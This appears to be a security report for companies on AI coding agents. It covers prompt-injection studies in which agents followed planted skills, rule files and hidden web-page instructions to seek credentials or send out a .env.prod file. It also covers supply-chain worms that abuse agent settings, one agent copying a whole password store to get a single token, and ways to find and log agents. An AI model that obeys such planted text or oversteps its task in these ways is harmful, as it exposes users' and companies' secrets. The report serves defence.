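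An agent can also save the attacker work by adapting to the machine it runs on. In one test by Liu and colleagues, an agent followed planted instructions to find cloud credentials. It first searched the whole disk, found this inefficient and narrowed the search to the user's home directory. A conventional malicious script might have failed on a laptop set up in a way its author had not anticipated.

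eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) reports a demonstration of the repository route by Mozilla's 0DIN, which works on AI security. The repository looked clean, but it exposed Claude Code to prompt injection and put credentials at risk. One demonstration shows that an attack is possible, not how often it works.

The attack can fail at several points. The model may overlook the planted instruction or refuse it. If the model follows it, the client may ask the developer for permission or send the command to a classifier, and a sandbox may limit what the command can reach. But researchers have found flaws in such safeguards, including the approval checks that Liu and colleagues discuss and the plugin verification that Constantin describes in *Plugin4Shell* (2026).

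### A test with 2,826 malicious skills

*Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini CLI and Alibaba's Qwen Code, but not Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or Copilot. Researchers from two Australian universities worked on the study with Transurban, a toll road company where Gemini CLI and Qwen Code were the two agents available company-wide.

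The researchers took 471 Linux shell commands from Atomic Red Team, a public library that security teams use to rehearse attacks. Six language models each wrote a harmless-sounding description of every command, which produced 2,826 malicious skills. Each skill presented the harmful command as a routine setup step among legitimate tasks. The researchers placed each skill in its own test repository and asked both agents to build a simple web app there.

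The researchers counted 5,629 completed runs, excluding about two dozen in which a supplier's rate or capacity limit stopped the agent from producing any output. They classed Gemini CLI as exploited in 95.5% to 96.1% of its runs and Qwen Code in 71.6% to 74.0%.

Gemini CLI's rate varied by only 1.3 percentage points depending on which of the six models wrote the descriptions, while Qwen Code's ranged from 67.7% to 76.9%. One of the six was Llama 3 8B, a small model that anyone can run on their own computer, and its skills worked about as well as those from the commercial models. An attacker would not need an advanced model to write a convincing skill.

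### What "exploited" means

Yang and colleagues counted a run as exploited if the log showed that the agent had run the harmful command or intended to. A run therefore counted even if Gemini CLI only wrote that it would run the set-up step because the project's guidelines required it.

A separate check found evidence that the command had executed in one of the 5,629 runs. Yang and colleagues blame the test set-up, which gave each agent 120 seconds and used a restrictive sandbox. They say an agent typically announced its intention and ran out of time before the command finished.

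That may be right, but Yang and colleagues also defend the 120-second limit by saying that, in preliminary runs, it gave both agents time to start the harmful command or decline it. If agents were starting the command, the check should have found more than one trace, unless the logging missed many of them. They acknowledge that an agent's own sandboxing can bypass part of the logging. The study provides strong evidence that the two models accepted the planted instruction, but almost none about how often the command would have run on a developer's laptop.

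The researchers judged the logs more carefully, using three small language models that read each log and voted. A model that voted "exploited" had to quote a supporting line, and a program discarded the verdict if the quotation did not appear in the log. The lower figure in each range comes from the majority vote. The higher figure adds 16 Gemini and 67 Qwen runs that the majority missed, in which the agent had clearly committed to running the command.

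The three judges mostly agreed about Gemini CLI. For Qwen Code, one judge counted 22.4% of runs as exploited, another 72.3%, and the third 94.8%, and their agreement was no better than chance. Qwen Code often mentioned the set-up step and then moved on to the coding task, so it was hard to tell what the agent intended.

To settle these cases, one of the researchers read 220 of the disputed logs without seeing the votes. This gave estimates of 95.5% for Gemini CLI and 70.9% for Qwen Code, with a margin of error of about five points for Qwen Code. These estimates agree with the automated figures, which is reassuring, though a second reader from outside the team would have made the check more convincing.

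### What automatic approval changes

Both agents ran with every action approved automatically. This probably had little effect on the published rates, since a model can write that it will run a command whether or not a permission prompt follows. The setting matters more for whether the command runs, because with prompts on, the developer would have seen it first and could have refused it.

In Anthropic's staged test of its own prompts, people refused 14% of dangerous commands and auto mode blocked 89%. If 100 developers each gave Gemini CLI a malicious skill and the agent requested the harmful command in 96 cases, developers as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would approve about 83 of those commands. A classifier as good as auto mode's would let through about 11, and with no check at all, all 96 would run. Anthropic used different commands and a different agent, so the true numbers could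 be far from these, but a company's exposure clearly depends heavily on how commands are checked before they run.

Automatic approval is also a realistic condition to test, given that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode.

The task's wording is less typical. It told the agents to review the available skills, carry out the necessary steps without asking questions and keep going until the app was ready. A developer who types "fix the failing test" gives an agent less encouragement to run whatever a skill describes as necessary.

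### Why some of the attacks failed

When the agents avoided the harmful command, it was rarely because they had recognised it as dangerous. Only 112 runs (1.99% of all completed runs) contained an explicit refusal on safety grounds, out of the 843 that did not count as exploited. In another 421, the agent never mentioned the set-up step, and in 236 it mentioned the step but neither committed to it nor refused. In the remaining 74, Qwen Code dismissed the step as irrelevant to the web app.

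Qwen Code's lower rate is therefore a poor guide to its safety. In about half of its unexploited runs, it did not mention the planted step. A later version that followed project instructions more thoroughly could be easier to exploit, even though developers would consider it a better agent.

Some refusals did show that the agent recognized the danger. In one case, Gemini CLI and Qwen Code received the same skill, which disguised a harmful script as help with a Python project. Gemini CLI said it would follow the project's guidelines. Qwen Code examined the script, found that it read a system file listing user accounts, and decided to build the app without the script.

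The purpose of the command also affected the results, mainly for Qwen Code. The table gives five of the study's 11 categories.

| Purpose of the harmful command | Gemini CLI exploited | Qwen Code exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Getting into a system | 95.2% | 87.2% |
| Hiding from security tools | 96.1% | 84.7% |
| Stealing account names and passwords | 97.1% | 70.1% |
| Disrupting or destroying data | 87.9% | 56.2% |
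| Sending stolen data out | 95.5% | 38.5% |

Yang and colleagues suggest that Qwen Code resisted commands that were plainly outside a developer's local task, such as sending files to an unknown server. That explanation fits the pattern, but the 38.5% figure comes from only 65 runs of about 11 different commands, and another selection of commands could have changed it noticeably. The credential results are more worrying for a company because both agents accepted most of those commands.

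The researchers describe their rates as a lower bound, arguing that an agent fooled by such a simple disguise would also fall for a more elaborate one. They did not test this. Every skill used the same disguise, and they acknowledge elsewhere that another could give materially different rates. A more elaborate attack might work more often, or it might be easier for the model to detect.

### An earlier test that recorded commands

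Liu and colleagues had already measured whether agents run the planted commands, which Yang and colleagues mostly could not measure. They tested 2025 versions of Cursor and GitHub Copilot with 314 attacks covering 70 known techniques. They planted the text in a coding rule file, a set of project instructions for the agent that developers often copy from the internet. The researchers gave each agent an ordinary task in one of five real codebases and recorded the commands it executed.

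The attacks succeeded between 41% and 84% of the time. Success rates were similar across programming languages, and the attacks worked with several models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agents searched for SSH keys and cloud credentials, created user accounts and changed login settings. These actions are better evidence than a statement of intent, although both products and their models have changed a great deal since.

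Disabling the agent's terminal did not completely remove the danger. An agent that can only edit files can still write harmful code that the developer may later run as part of normal work. A security team that judges an agent only by whether it has a shell would miss this risk.

Neither of these academic teams sells a security product, unlike most of the companies whose surveys and alert counts describe coding agents. Singapore's National Research Foundation funded the work by Liu and colleagues. Transurban supported the skill study and had a practical interest in the results because its engineers were already using such agents.

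### A web page and a file of passwords

In October 2026, Adversa AI, which sells security for AI agents, published a test of Copilot's terminal version. According to Heaton, the researchers had the agent read a single web page containing hidden instructions. The agent followed them, and 28 seconds later the attacker's server received the contents of `.env.prod`, a file that often holds the passwords and keys for a project's live systems. Nothing on the screen showed that a file had left the laptop.

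Copilot was in autopilot mode, which is off by default and carries out steps without stopping to ask. Brethof AI's *GitHub Copilot CLI review* found that Copilot's terminal version normally asks whether to trust the folder, then asks for permission before it first changes files or runs commands. But according to Adversa AI's *GitHub Copilot Agent Security Risks*, a developer can remove every approval step for tools, terminal commands and file changes with a single command or setting.

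With the prompts on, the attack would probably have needed the developer's approval at least once, though the developer might well have given it.

The result also depended on the model. One model carried out the attack in 50% of attempts, while two others refused. Heaton does not give the number of attempts, so the 50% may be imprecise, but the comparison is still useful because the agent and the web page were the same. Adversa notes that developers who leave Copilot's model selection on Auto neither choose the model nor see which one they get. The same page could therefore compromise one developer's machine and not a colleague's, even if their settings were identical.

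### GitHub's reply

Heaton reports that GitHub does not consider Adversa's finding a vulnerability because the user chose to point the agent at untrusted content.

This argument has some merit. Copilot asks before acting unless the user turns that off, and Adversa's test required that the user had done so. A vulnerability is usually a program's failure to enforce one of its own rules, which its maker can fix. Here the program carried out the model's requests without asking, as autopilot mode is meant to do. GitHub could not remove the risk with an ordinary patch as long as models sometimes mistake outside text for instructions.

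A user who asks an agent to read a web page has not asked it to follow instructions on that page, let alone send a password file to a stranger. Programmers often look things up on the web and can't know in advance which pages contain hidden instructions. If every page written by someone else counts as untrusted, GitHub's advice rules out autopilot for much of normal programming.

The refusals by two models further weaken GitHub's case because they suggest that GitHub can reduce the risk itself, for instance by having Auto avoid models that fail this kind of test when autopilot is on. A user who cannot see which model is running also cannot judge how risky the page is. Even if GitHub is right about the word "vulnerability", it may still be responsible for part of the danger.

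GitHub's reply matters more to a CISO than the label because the user GitHub holds responsible is one of the company's developers, while the passwords belong to the company. A security team could wait indefinitely for GitHub to fix the problem, but it can already stop developers from skipping the prompts.

### How much the models differ

The three tests give very different success rates, partly because they count different things.

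| Test | Agent and model | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Cursor and Copilot, 2025 versions with several models | The agent ran the planted commands | 41% to 84% |
| Yang and colleagues | Gemini CLI with Gemini 3 Flash | The agent stated that it would run the command, or ran it | 95.5% to 96.1% |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen Code with Qwen3 Coder Plus | The agent stated that it would run the command, or ran it | 71.6% to 74.0% |
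| Adversa AI, as described by Heaton | Copilot's terminal version with one model | The agent carried out the attack | 50% |
| Adversa AI, as described by Heaton | Copilot's terminal version with two other models | The agent carried out the attack | Both refused |

The agents, attacks and definitions of success all changed from one test to the next, so these rows don't show that models got worse in early 2026 and better by October. Measuring progress would require running the same attacks against older and newer models, in the same agent and with the same approval settings.

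Adversa's comparison between models is the cleanest of the three, and it shows that two models available in October could resist an attack that worked half the time on another. This is encouraging, but it does not show that newer models are generally safer, or that the two that refused would also refuse a different page. The 96% for Gemini CLI is for Gemini 3 Flash. Google has since released newer models, so the figure may not describe the agent that developers use today.

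Even a large improvement may leave a company exposed, because an attacker can try many times. If a model refuses 99% of planted instructions and 100 independent attempts reach the company's agents, the chance that at least one works is about 63%. In practice the attempts would not be fully independent, since a model that refuses one version of an attack will probably refuse close copies, but attackers can keep changing the text until something works.

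### From a test to a company's laptops

The success rate in a controlled attack is the share of attempts that work once the agent has read the planted text. It does not include the chance that a developer's agent will encounter such text, which could be high or very low.

Yang and colleagues cite an earlier study that examined 98,380 skills from community registries and confirmed 157 as malicious, or about one in 630. Snyk found that developers who had any skills had 18 on average. A developer who picked 18 at random from the 98,380 would have about a 3% chance of getting at least one malicious skill. Developers don't pick at random, though. They may prefer well-known skills, which would lower the risk, but attackers imitate trusted names, which would raise it.

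Liu and colleagues also cite a much higher figure, from a Snyk scan of 3,984 public skills in which 13.4% had critical security issues. This figure doesn't measure the share of malicious skills, because a skill can have a serious flaw without malicious intent.

Attackers are trying to reach coding agents. Abbi Labs' *Breakdown* describes 531 web domains that served the same file, which contained instructions for agents to copy a project's entire history to an unfamiliar server. Unit 42, the Palo Alto Networks research team that found the file in December 2026, does not know whether any agent followed them. Neither the number of planted files nor the success rate of laboratory attacks can show whether any did.

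The tests also leave out most of a company's defences. Yang and colleagues ran their agents in isolated folders and acknowledge that outside security layers might intervene on a real system. A company's laptops may have managed settings, a sandbox and EDR, but they may also hold far more valuable credentials than a test folder does. To find out how often an attack would succeed against its own agents, a company would have to plant harmless instructions on laptops configured like its developers' and see which commands ran.

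## What incidents have shown

Malware on a developer's laptop has the developer's permissions, so it can read the same `.env` files and SSH keys as a coding agent without going through a model. An attack that involved an agent is therefore evidence about agents only if it would have failed, or done less harm, on a laptop without one.

Four attacks on developers between July 2025 and August 2026 left enough public evidence to apply that test. In all four, attackers used a stolen or poorly restricted credential to change software that developers trusted.

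### A destructive prompt in Amazon Q

Amazon Q Developer is Amazon's AI coding assistant, available as a VS Code extension. According to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025), the supposed attacker told the news site 404 Media that they submitted a change to the extension's public code on July 13, 2025, and then received "admin credentials on a silver platter". On July 17, Amazon released version 1.84.0 of the extension, which contained a planted prompt meant to make an AI agent destroy data.

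AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) confirms that the extension's automated build system held a GitHub token with more rights than it needed. The attacker used the token to add malicious code, and the next release automatically included it.

Vulners' copy of the public vulnerability entry, *CVE-2025-8217 Inert Malicious script injected into Amazon Q Developer Visual Studio Code*, describes malicious code designed to call Amazon Q's command-line agent when the extension started. A syntax error stopped it, and AWS found that it had changed nothing in customers' environments. Developers had installed the extension more than 964,000 times over its whole history, but that total doesn't show how many laptops received the affected version, 1.84.0.

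The attacker could have deleted files without an agent, because ordinary code in a VS Code extension runs with the user's rights. But a one-paragraph English prompt could work on many laptops that were set up differently, and malware scanners might overlook it. The attack would work only if the command-line agent was installed and the model followed the prompt. Because of the syntax error, the incident can't show whether the model would have followed it.

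A customer's security team had little chance of noticing the malicious change, because it arrived in a normal update to an extension from AWS, a trusted supplier. AWS itself learned of it from outside researchers. In its first notice, on July 23, AWS called the change "attempted" and said it had not affected end users. By July 25, AWS had revised the notice to say that the malicious code had gone out with the extension and was still present, though unable to run, wherever version 1.84.0 remained installed. A team that read only the first version could reasonably have concluded that nothing had reached its laptops.

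### Nx and the agents already on the laptop

The attack on Nx a month later did real damage. Nx is a build system for software projects, with about six million installs a week. According to Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's own account, attackers exploited a flaw in one of the project's automated GitHub checks, stole the token Nx used to publish its packages, and released malicious versions on npm on August 26, 2025.

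Each malicious version ran a script when installed. The script searched the computer for sensitive data, tried to use AI tools such as Claude and Gemini if they were present, and uploaded the results to a public GitHub repository. *s1ngularity* (Kurmi, 2025), an analysis for the security company StepSecurity, calls this the first documented case of malware using AI command-line tools to search for and steal data.

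Some developers got the malicious versions of Nx without choosing to install them. According to the timeline in Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*, Nx's own VS Code extension had been installing them automatically, and Nx released a version of the extension without that feature about five hours after discovering this.

Strumpflohner says the packages were available for four hours, and Kurmi says just over five. According to BeyondMachines, a security news site, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz counted more than 1,000 valid GitHub tokens, dozens of valid cloud credentials and npm tokens, and about 20,000 leaked files. On August 28, after npm had removed the packages, the attackers began using stolen tokens to make some victims' private repositories public.

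Most of this theft would probably have happened even on laptops without an agent. The script searched for secrets itself, and many of its targets, such as SSH keys, are in the same place on most developers' machines. An agent could have found secrets in less obvious places, but Wiz's totals don't separate what the AI tools found from what the script found. The attackers needed only the stolen tokens to expose private repositories later.

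The attack undermines the common reassurance that a careful developer reads the permission prompts. The malware tried to start the agents itself, and a program that starts an agent can often choose its permission mode too, unless managed settings prevent this. A developer who had used Claude Code only in Manual mode might have had no more protection than one who always skipped the prompts. Malware could also use an installed agent that nobody had opened for months.

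Members of the public alerted the Nx team, which could then tell that the packages had not come from its normal release process because they lacked provenance, a signed record of where a package was built. npm installed them anyway because it doesn't require that record. Victims' employers could find the stolen data in public repositories, but only if they knew which GitHub accounts their developers used. EDR on an affected laptop could also have recorded a package installation starting an AI agent, which is probably rare enough to justify an alert, even though agents routinely start installations.

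### From installing a package to opening a project

Shai-Hulud is a family of worms (self-spreading programs) that steal developers' credentials and use them to infect more software. According to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*, a toolkit known as Mini Shai-Hulud became public in May 2026, and new variants followed quickly.

One variant, Miasma, changed how it spread within a week. On June 1 it infected 32 packages published under a Red Hat name, using scripts that run at installation. On June 3 it infected 57 packages with a different technique that many security tools did not check for. Between June 3 and June 5 it stopped relying on package installation.

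Kurmi's *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* reports that on June 5 attackers used a contributor's compromised account to add configuration files to one of Microsoft's public repositories. If a developer opened the project in Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor or VS Code, those files started a program that collected credentials. GitHub responded by disabling 73 Microsoft repositories, but that number doesn't show how many repositories contained the files or how many developers opened them.

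On July 8, npm stopped running packages' install scripts by default (Yassin and Rapoport, 2026, *Shai-Hulud's New Frontier*). For developers with the new default, this closed the route that the Nx attackers had used, but the worm returned less than a month later.

Elastic Security Labs traced the new wave to August 4, when attackers compromised the maintainer of keyv, a data storage library with more than 600 million downloads in the previous month. The worm used the maintainer's stolen credentials to infect other packages, then spread to unrelated publishers. The Hacker News' *Keyv-Linked npm Worm Poisons Hundreds of Packages* (2026) collected counts from two security companies, SafeDep and Aikido, which differ widely from each other and from Microsoft's.

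| Who counted | Packages | Infected versions |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDep, checked in npm's registry | 79 | 353 |
| SafeDep, wider monitoring | 353 | 442 |
| Microsoft | More than 400 | Not given |
| Aikido | At least 868 | 1,381 |

Aikido reported later than SafeDep, so some of the difference between their totals may be real growth. But without a complete public list, others could not reproduce Aikido's total or SafeDep's wider one. None of these figures measures how many laptops were infected. Downloads of keyv don't measure that either, because one build server can download the same package many times a day and may be using an older, clean version.

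### What the August worm did with agents' settings

According to Microsoft's analysis, the worm typically started through an install script, so it first reached machines that still allowed such scripts. On a developer's laptop, it kept running in the background after the installation. It collected credentials from files, command histories and command-line tools, then used them to log in to npm, GitHub and cloud services and look for more credentials there. With any token that could publish packages, it could infect every package the token's owner published.

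The worm could also use stolen GitHub credentials to add settings files for Claude Code and VS Code to projects. When a developer later used either tool in such a project, the worm could start again.

Suppose one developer on a team of ten installs a package infected with a worm. The other nine have install scripts turned off, so the package can't infect their laptops. The worm uses the first developer's GitHub login to add a settings file to the team's repository. When a colleague downloads the latest code and opens it in Claude Code, that file can start the worm on a second laptop, even though the colleague had good reason to trust the project.

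The worm also spread between projects on a single laptop. Sonar's *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents* describes it searching the disk for other projects with Claude Code or VS Code settings and adding the same hooks to them. Tenable, another security company, found that part of the worm looked for the configuration files of many AI coding tools by name, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Copilot.

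According to Microsoft, the agent's client starts a program in this campaign because a settings file specifies it. The attack therefore doesn't need to manipulate the model, although LeadDev's article on the campaign refers to "malicious instructions" spreading between developers, which sounds like prompt injection. A model that refuses every planted instruction would give no protection against this attack, and a classifier that reviews the model's commands would probably have nothing to review.

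According to Microsoft, the Shai-Hulud worm used stolen GitHub credentials to change repositories, so a company whose agents could only read code could still have found infected settings in its projects if one of its developers could write to those projects. LeadDev instead presents the worm as exploiting agents' write access to code, which 81% of its respondents reported.

Without agents, the August worm would still have infected its first victims, stolen their credentials and spread through npm. It could also have spread through shared projects, because VS Code can run a project's tasks without any AI. The agent's settings file let the worm reach developers it would otherwise have missed: those who opened an infected project in Claude Code but not in VS Code, and who had not installed an infected package. Microsoft doesn't say how many laptops the worm reached that way.

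Yassin and Rapoport, writing for Backslash Security, give the settings files a larger role than Microsoft does. They argue that the worm had begun running through developers' own tools and no longer depended entirely on package installation. Both accounts can be accurate, since Microsoft treats the settings files as a second route. However, Backslash sells protection for AI coding tools, and Microsoft's more detailed analysis identifies the install script as the usual starting point. The settings files are likely to matter more as fewer laptops run install scripts.

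### What companies could see of the worm

A company with Microsoft's EDR product had several chances to catch the worm. Microsoft lists alerts for unusual script activity and for attempts to access credentials, and it published searches that find copies of the worm in agents' and editors' settings folders. But Sophos found that harmless agents often set off credential alerts too, so an analyst who had spent the summer closing such alerts could easily have closed one caused by the worm.

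Missing provenance, the clue that had helped the Nx team, was also less dependable. In some cases the August worm published infected packages through a project's legitimate release system, which gave them valid provenance.

Removing a package might not be enough to clean up, because the settings files could remain in several versions of a project and restart the worm later. Microsoft also found that the worm sometimes tried to install a component that watched a stolen token and could do damage if the owner cancelled the token, which is normally the first thing a security team does. Microsoft therefore advises companies to replace credentials from a computer they know to be clean.

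Deepwatch, which monitors companies' systems for attacks, describes an investigation in which its analysts discovered unmanaged AI tools after Microsoft's Defender stopped a Mini Shai-Hulud attack. Defender protected the company without anyone needing to know that the tools were there. The analysts write that without the block, they would probably have been left searching through Defender's records. This is one case, reported by a company that sells monitoring, and "unmanaged" doesn't necessarily mean that nobody knew about the tools. Still, it is the event that comes closest to showing a security team learning about AI tools on its machines because of an attack.

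### Why the Binance theft doesn't count

The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 involved engineers' laptops and an AI tool. Public accounts don't establish whether the tool was a coding agent on one of those laptops. If it was, this would be by far the most expensive incident of its kind.

*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's incident report. In September, an engineer who was looking for a new job downloaded what appeared to be a coding test and infected his computer. On October 20, the attackers used that computer and "an internal AI tool" to take control of two other developers' systems. They emptied the exchange's wallets nine days later.

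An internal AI tool could be a coding agent, a chatbot connected to company documents, or an agent running on a server. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal says that the only new element was the use of the victim's own AI, and that none of the other steps required a model. Segal doesn't identify the tool either. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the day after the theft, pointed to an engineer's compromised laptop. Malware there would have had the engineer's rights with or without AI.

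### What an agent adds to malware

Once attackers control a laptop, a coding agent gives them little they don't already have. The Nx attack would have been serious even at a company that had banned AI tools, because the same tokens would still have been on the disks. Strumpflohner therefore advises developers to keep fewer unprotected credentials on their machines, which would limit the damage from both malware and agents.

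Agents matter more on laptops that the attackers have not yet reached. Each agent that reads settings from a project is another program that might run something harmful when a developer opens that project. Agents have added to a risk that editors already posed. How much they add depends on the tools developers use. A team that works only in VS Code may face little extra risk from a second settings file, while a team that works mainly in a terminal may be exposed to this kind of attack for the first time.

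The agent seems less valuable to attackers as a search tool. The malware in the Nx attack tried to use AI tools to search, but Microsoft's analysis of the August worm describes only the worm's own search code. Attackers have reasons to avoid agents, since a model may refuse the request, the request normally goes to the company that runs the model, and the agent may keep a log, like the Codex logs that helped Huntress distinguish a developer's work from an intrusion. An agent would help most on a laptop with files in unusual places, where a fixed script would miss them.

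Attackers can also benefit when a program that the company trusts starts their malware. If a company's EDR software ignores everything that known agents start, it will also ignore the worm when Claude Code starts it.

None of the four attacks used the kind of prompt injection that researchers have tested most. The Amazon Q attack came closest, but its prompt was inside malicious code and never took effect. Attackers may still find it easier to use stolen credentials and infected packages, or successful prompt injections may go unrecognised because the record of an agent's commands can be as ambiguous as the one Elastic found on a developer's Mac.

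### An accident with no attacker

An agent can also expose a company's secrets without being attacked. In Fishbein's data, one agent copied a Mac's whole password store to get a single token. This exposure would probably not have happened without the agent, because a developer usually looks up only the token they need.

Fishbein did not class the case as an attack. But while the copy existed, the passwords lacked the protection macOS gives its password store. A worm like Shai-Hulud searching the disk at that moment could have found passwords that would otherwise have been harder to reach. The security software detected the copying, but its record would not normally include the agent's reason for copying everything.

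Agents also damage files by mistake, as many of the problem reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describe. People delete the wrong folder without agents too, so the risk agents add is the difference between their rate of mistakes and their users'. That difference can't be calculated from problem reports, because they don't record how many tasks went well or how often developers make the same mistakes themselves.

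## How organisations have found the agents they have

Deepwatch's analysts found one company's unmanaged AI tools only after malware set off an alert. A company that wants to find its agents sooner can search at least six kinds of record. It needs to answer three questions to judge the agents' shell access, and half of these kinds of record help with little more than the first.

| Where a company can look | Is an agent installed? | What may it do? | What did it do? |
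|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase and login records | Only if the company pays for it or manages the login | No | Logins and account changes at most |
| Network logs | Probably, if the laptop contacts an AI company | No | Connections, but not commands |
| Device-management lists of installed software | Yes, if it has an ordinary installer | No | No |
| Searches with EDR or osquery | Yes, if the search covers that agent | Partly, such as whether it is in an auto-approve mode | EDR records commands, but usually not the reason for them |
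| Scans of configuration files | Yes, if the scanner supports that agent | Yes, if the scanner reads the permission rules | Sometimes, from saved transcripts |
| Hooks that log each action | Yes, once it runs with the hook in place | Only what it has already done | Yes, for the actions the agent's client reports |

### One laptop, six searches

Suppose a developer installs Claude Code through npm on a company's Windows laptop without the security team's knowledge. The developer pays for it personally and adds an MCP server that runs on the same machine.

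When a developer uses an agent through a personal account, the company has no record of buying it or of the developer logging in. Unapproved MCP servers are just as hard to find in these records because, as tianpan.co's *Shadow MCP* (2026) points out, they run on credentials the engineer already had. Login records contain little even about agents the company pays for. According to CodeNote's *How to Get Audit Logs on Cursor Teams Without Upgrading to Enterprise*, Cursor's audit log for large customers covers events such as logins, new members and changed settings, but not prompts or generated code.

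The network logs record that the laptop contacts Anthropic but, as Lyzr notes, not what the agent does on the laptop. The MCP server may leave no trace in these logs, because many MCP servers exchange data with the agent inside the laptop, as WorkOS explains. Network logs are better for finding MCP servers hosted elsewhere. dope.security's *MCP Servers Are the New Shadow IT* lists 56 common web domains for these.

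Device-management software probably misses the agent too. Microsoft's Intune, which many companies use to manage laptops, finds ordinary Windows programs through their uninstall entries in the registry, and a tool installed through npm normally doesn't create one. Intune would report even less if the developer owned the laptop, because according to Flexera it provides no data on unmanaged applications on personally owned devices.

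An EDR search is more likely to find agents. A preview feature of Microsoft's Defender lists the agents on a laptop with their users, versions, MCP servers and auto-approve status. It requires a particular licence and Defender's own antivirus in active mode, so a company that relies on another antivirus product may get no results. In June, Shteinberg (2026) announced in *The next frontier in endpoint security* that the feature covered more than 20 types of agent on Windows and macOS, but Microsoft's documentation describes discovery only on Windows. Many programmers use Macs, so a company should check whether its version covers macOS before taking an empty list as evidence that it has no agents.

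A list of known agents also misses any agent that isn't on it. Palo Alto Networks' *A Quarter of Innovation with Koi Agentic Endpoint Security* makes this argument to promote a product that uses a language model to recognise new agents, but the argument is sound. Security teams can write their own searches with osquery, an open-source program that lets them query a computer's state as if it were a database, but they have to know what to search for. Reedy, in *Enterprise AI security company*, describes a company with about 35 Macs and Linux machines that uses osquery to look for risky extensions in editors such as Cursor, and gets answers to new security questions in seconds.

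A configuration scan would find both the agent and the MCP server. GitGuardian's *AI agents and MCP inventory* describes a scanner that also collects the email address on the agent's subscription, which in this example would show that the developer was paying for it personally. The scanner runs on a schedule and reads the files on the laptop without uploading them by default. It can rebuild earlier MCP calls from the agent's saved transcripts, which helps investigators after an event.

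The hook log, finally, is empty unless the company had already put hooks on every laptop.

### What a full list can still leave out

A company could run that scan on every machine and still not know what its agents are allowed to do. GitGuardian says the scanner collects information on agents, MCP servers, hooks and subscriptions, but doesn't mention allow rules or auto-approve modes. A CISO could learn from the results that 400 laptops have Claude Code, for example, but not how many let it run commands without approval.

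Defender reports auto-approve status, but it counts agents in a way that can hide differences between projects. Microsoft defines an agent as one combination of user, device and agent type, so Claude Code in 15 project folders appears as a single entry. This is sensible for counting, but Claude Code saves allow rules separately for each project, so that entry may cover 15 different sets of permissions.

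Lists of agents also leave out what developers have added to those agents. StepSecurity's *IDE & AI Agents* divides a developer's tools into coding tools, editor extensions, agent plugins, MCP servers and skills. Installing one plugin can add skills, hooks and MCP servers at once. StepSecurity, which sells an inventory of all five, says most organisations find agents they didn't know about, but it gives no figures.

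The list also has to be kept current. Pluto Security reports that at four of its customers, the number of distinct MCP servers on employees' computers grew by 72% to 98% between May and August 2026. Even if nobody had removed a server, a complete list from May would have covered only 51% to 58% of the servers in use by August. Four customers of one security company are a poor guide to companies in general, but at that rate of growth a yearly audit would soon be too out of date to be useful.

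### Elastic's record of every action

Elastic gave hundreds of its developers a coding agent with shell access and then realised it had no record of what the agent did. In August, van der Meulen (2026), an analyst on its security team, published an account of how the company built such a record for Cursor.

The record depends on hooks. When Cursor is about to run `npm test`, it pauses and sends a description of the command to a script of about 280 lines. The script immediately returns "allow", then writes the time, user, machine, model and command to a log file. Monitoring software already on the laptop copies that line to a central database. Cursor calls the same script at 12 other points, such as when the agent reads a file, edits one or starts a second agent.

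Elastic tried the script on one laptop for about six weeks before installing it across the company in May 2026. At first, its deployment software reported success everywhere while almost no data arrived, because Cursor reads its hook settings only when it starts and developers had left it open. Elastic had to prompt them to restart it. Earlier, Cursor had silently failed to run the script because its folder name contained a space. A security team that checked only whether the hooks were in place would have wrongly believed it was recording its agents.

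Within two months, the hooks had logged over 13 million events from more than 1,100 machines and nearly 900 users. Elastic's title calls these "tool calls", but one action can produce several events. According to Elastic's description of the hooks, a successful shell command produces three: one before it runs, one after, and one for the successful use of a tool. The number of actions was therefore well below 13 million. Even so, the log grew by about 200 entries per machine per day, weekends included, which is far more than anyone could read, so it is useful only to people who know what to search for.

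The company was surprised that file reads outnumbered shell commands by about four to one. The agent spent most of its time reading code before it changed anything. The shell is still a significant part of the agent's access, because one command can read or delete thousands of files but counts as a single event. The company was also surprised, given the number of installations, that nearly a fifth of the events came from Cursor's terminal version.

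The agents also read `.env` files constantly during ordinary work, so Elastic doesn't treat this as suspicious in itself. It suggests learning what is normal for each machine. If a laptop usually shows about four reads of credential files a day, 20 in an hour from outside the project would be worth investigating.

The log most clearly improved Elastic's knowledge of its MCP servers. Before, the company's list consisted of "whatever people remembered to mention". Afterwards, it had more than 300 servers, 86% of which were used by only one or two people. A review of only the popular servers would have covered about 40 and missed roughly 260. Elastic doesn't say how long the earlier list was, so the increase can't be measured. It also doesn't report that the log has exposed an attack.

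### Choosing what to record

Cursor's hooks can both record and block an agent's actions, but Elastic used them only to record, because it feared that developers would uninstall anything that slowed them down. The hook script approves each action before it touches the log file, so a logging fault can lose an entry but never delays a developer. Dangerous commands therefore run too, and the security team can only find them later.

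The second choice was to log commands, file paths and tool names, but not prompts, file contents or the model's replies. Elastic says this made the conversation with its engineers "straightforward instead of adversarial", because the security team could say that nobody was reading their code or their conversations. File contents may still reach the logs, because every log line also keeps the original message from Cursor, and Elastic doesn't explain how it keeps file contents out of that copy. Commands can also contain secrets, as Lakera found.

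The company also gives full access to the log only to the small team that runs the system, so its ordinary security staff cannot see these fields. This protects developers from casual curiosity, but it may slow down an investigation, because an analyst who receives an alert about a strange command may have to ask another team whether an agent ran it.

Elastic admits to several gaps:

- A developer with administrator rights can remove the hooks or edit the script, and on a Mac can change the log before the software copies it. The company looks for machines that stay active while their events stop, and recommends a separate inventory to find agents that run without hooks.
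- Some hooks reach laptops through the company's Cursor account, as on its Linux workstations, so they miss a developer who logs in to Cursor personally.
- The log has no view of intent, so planted instructions would show up only through the actions they caused.

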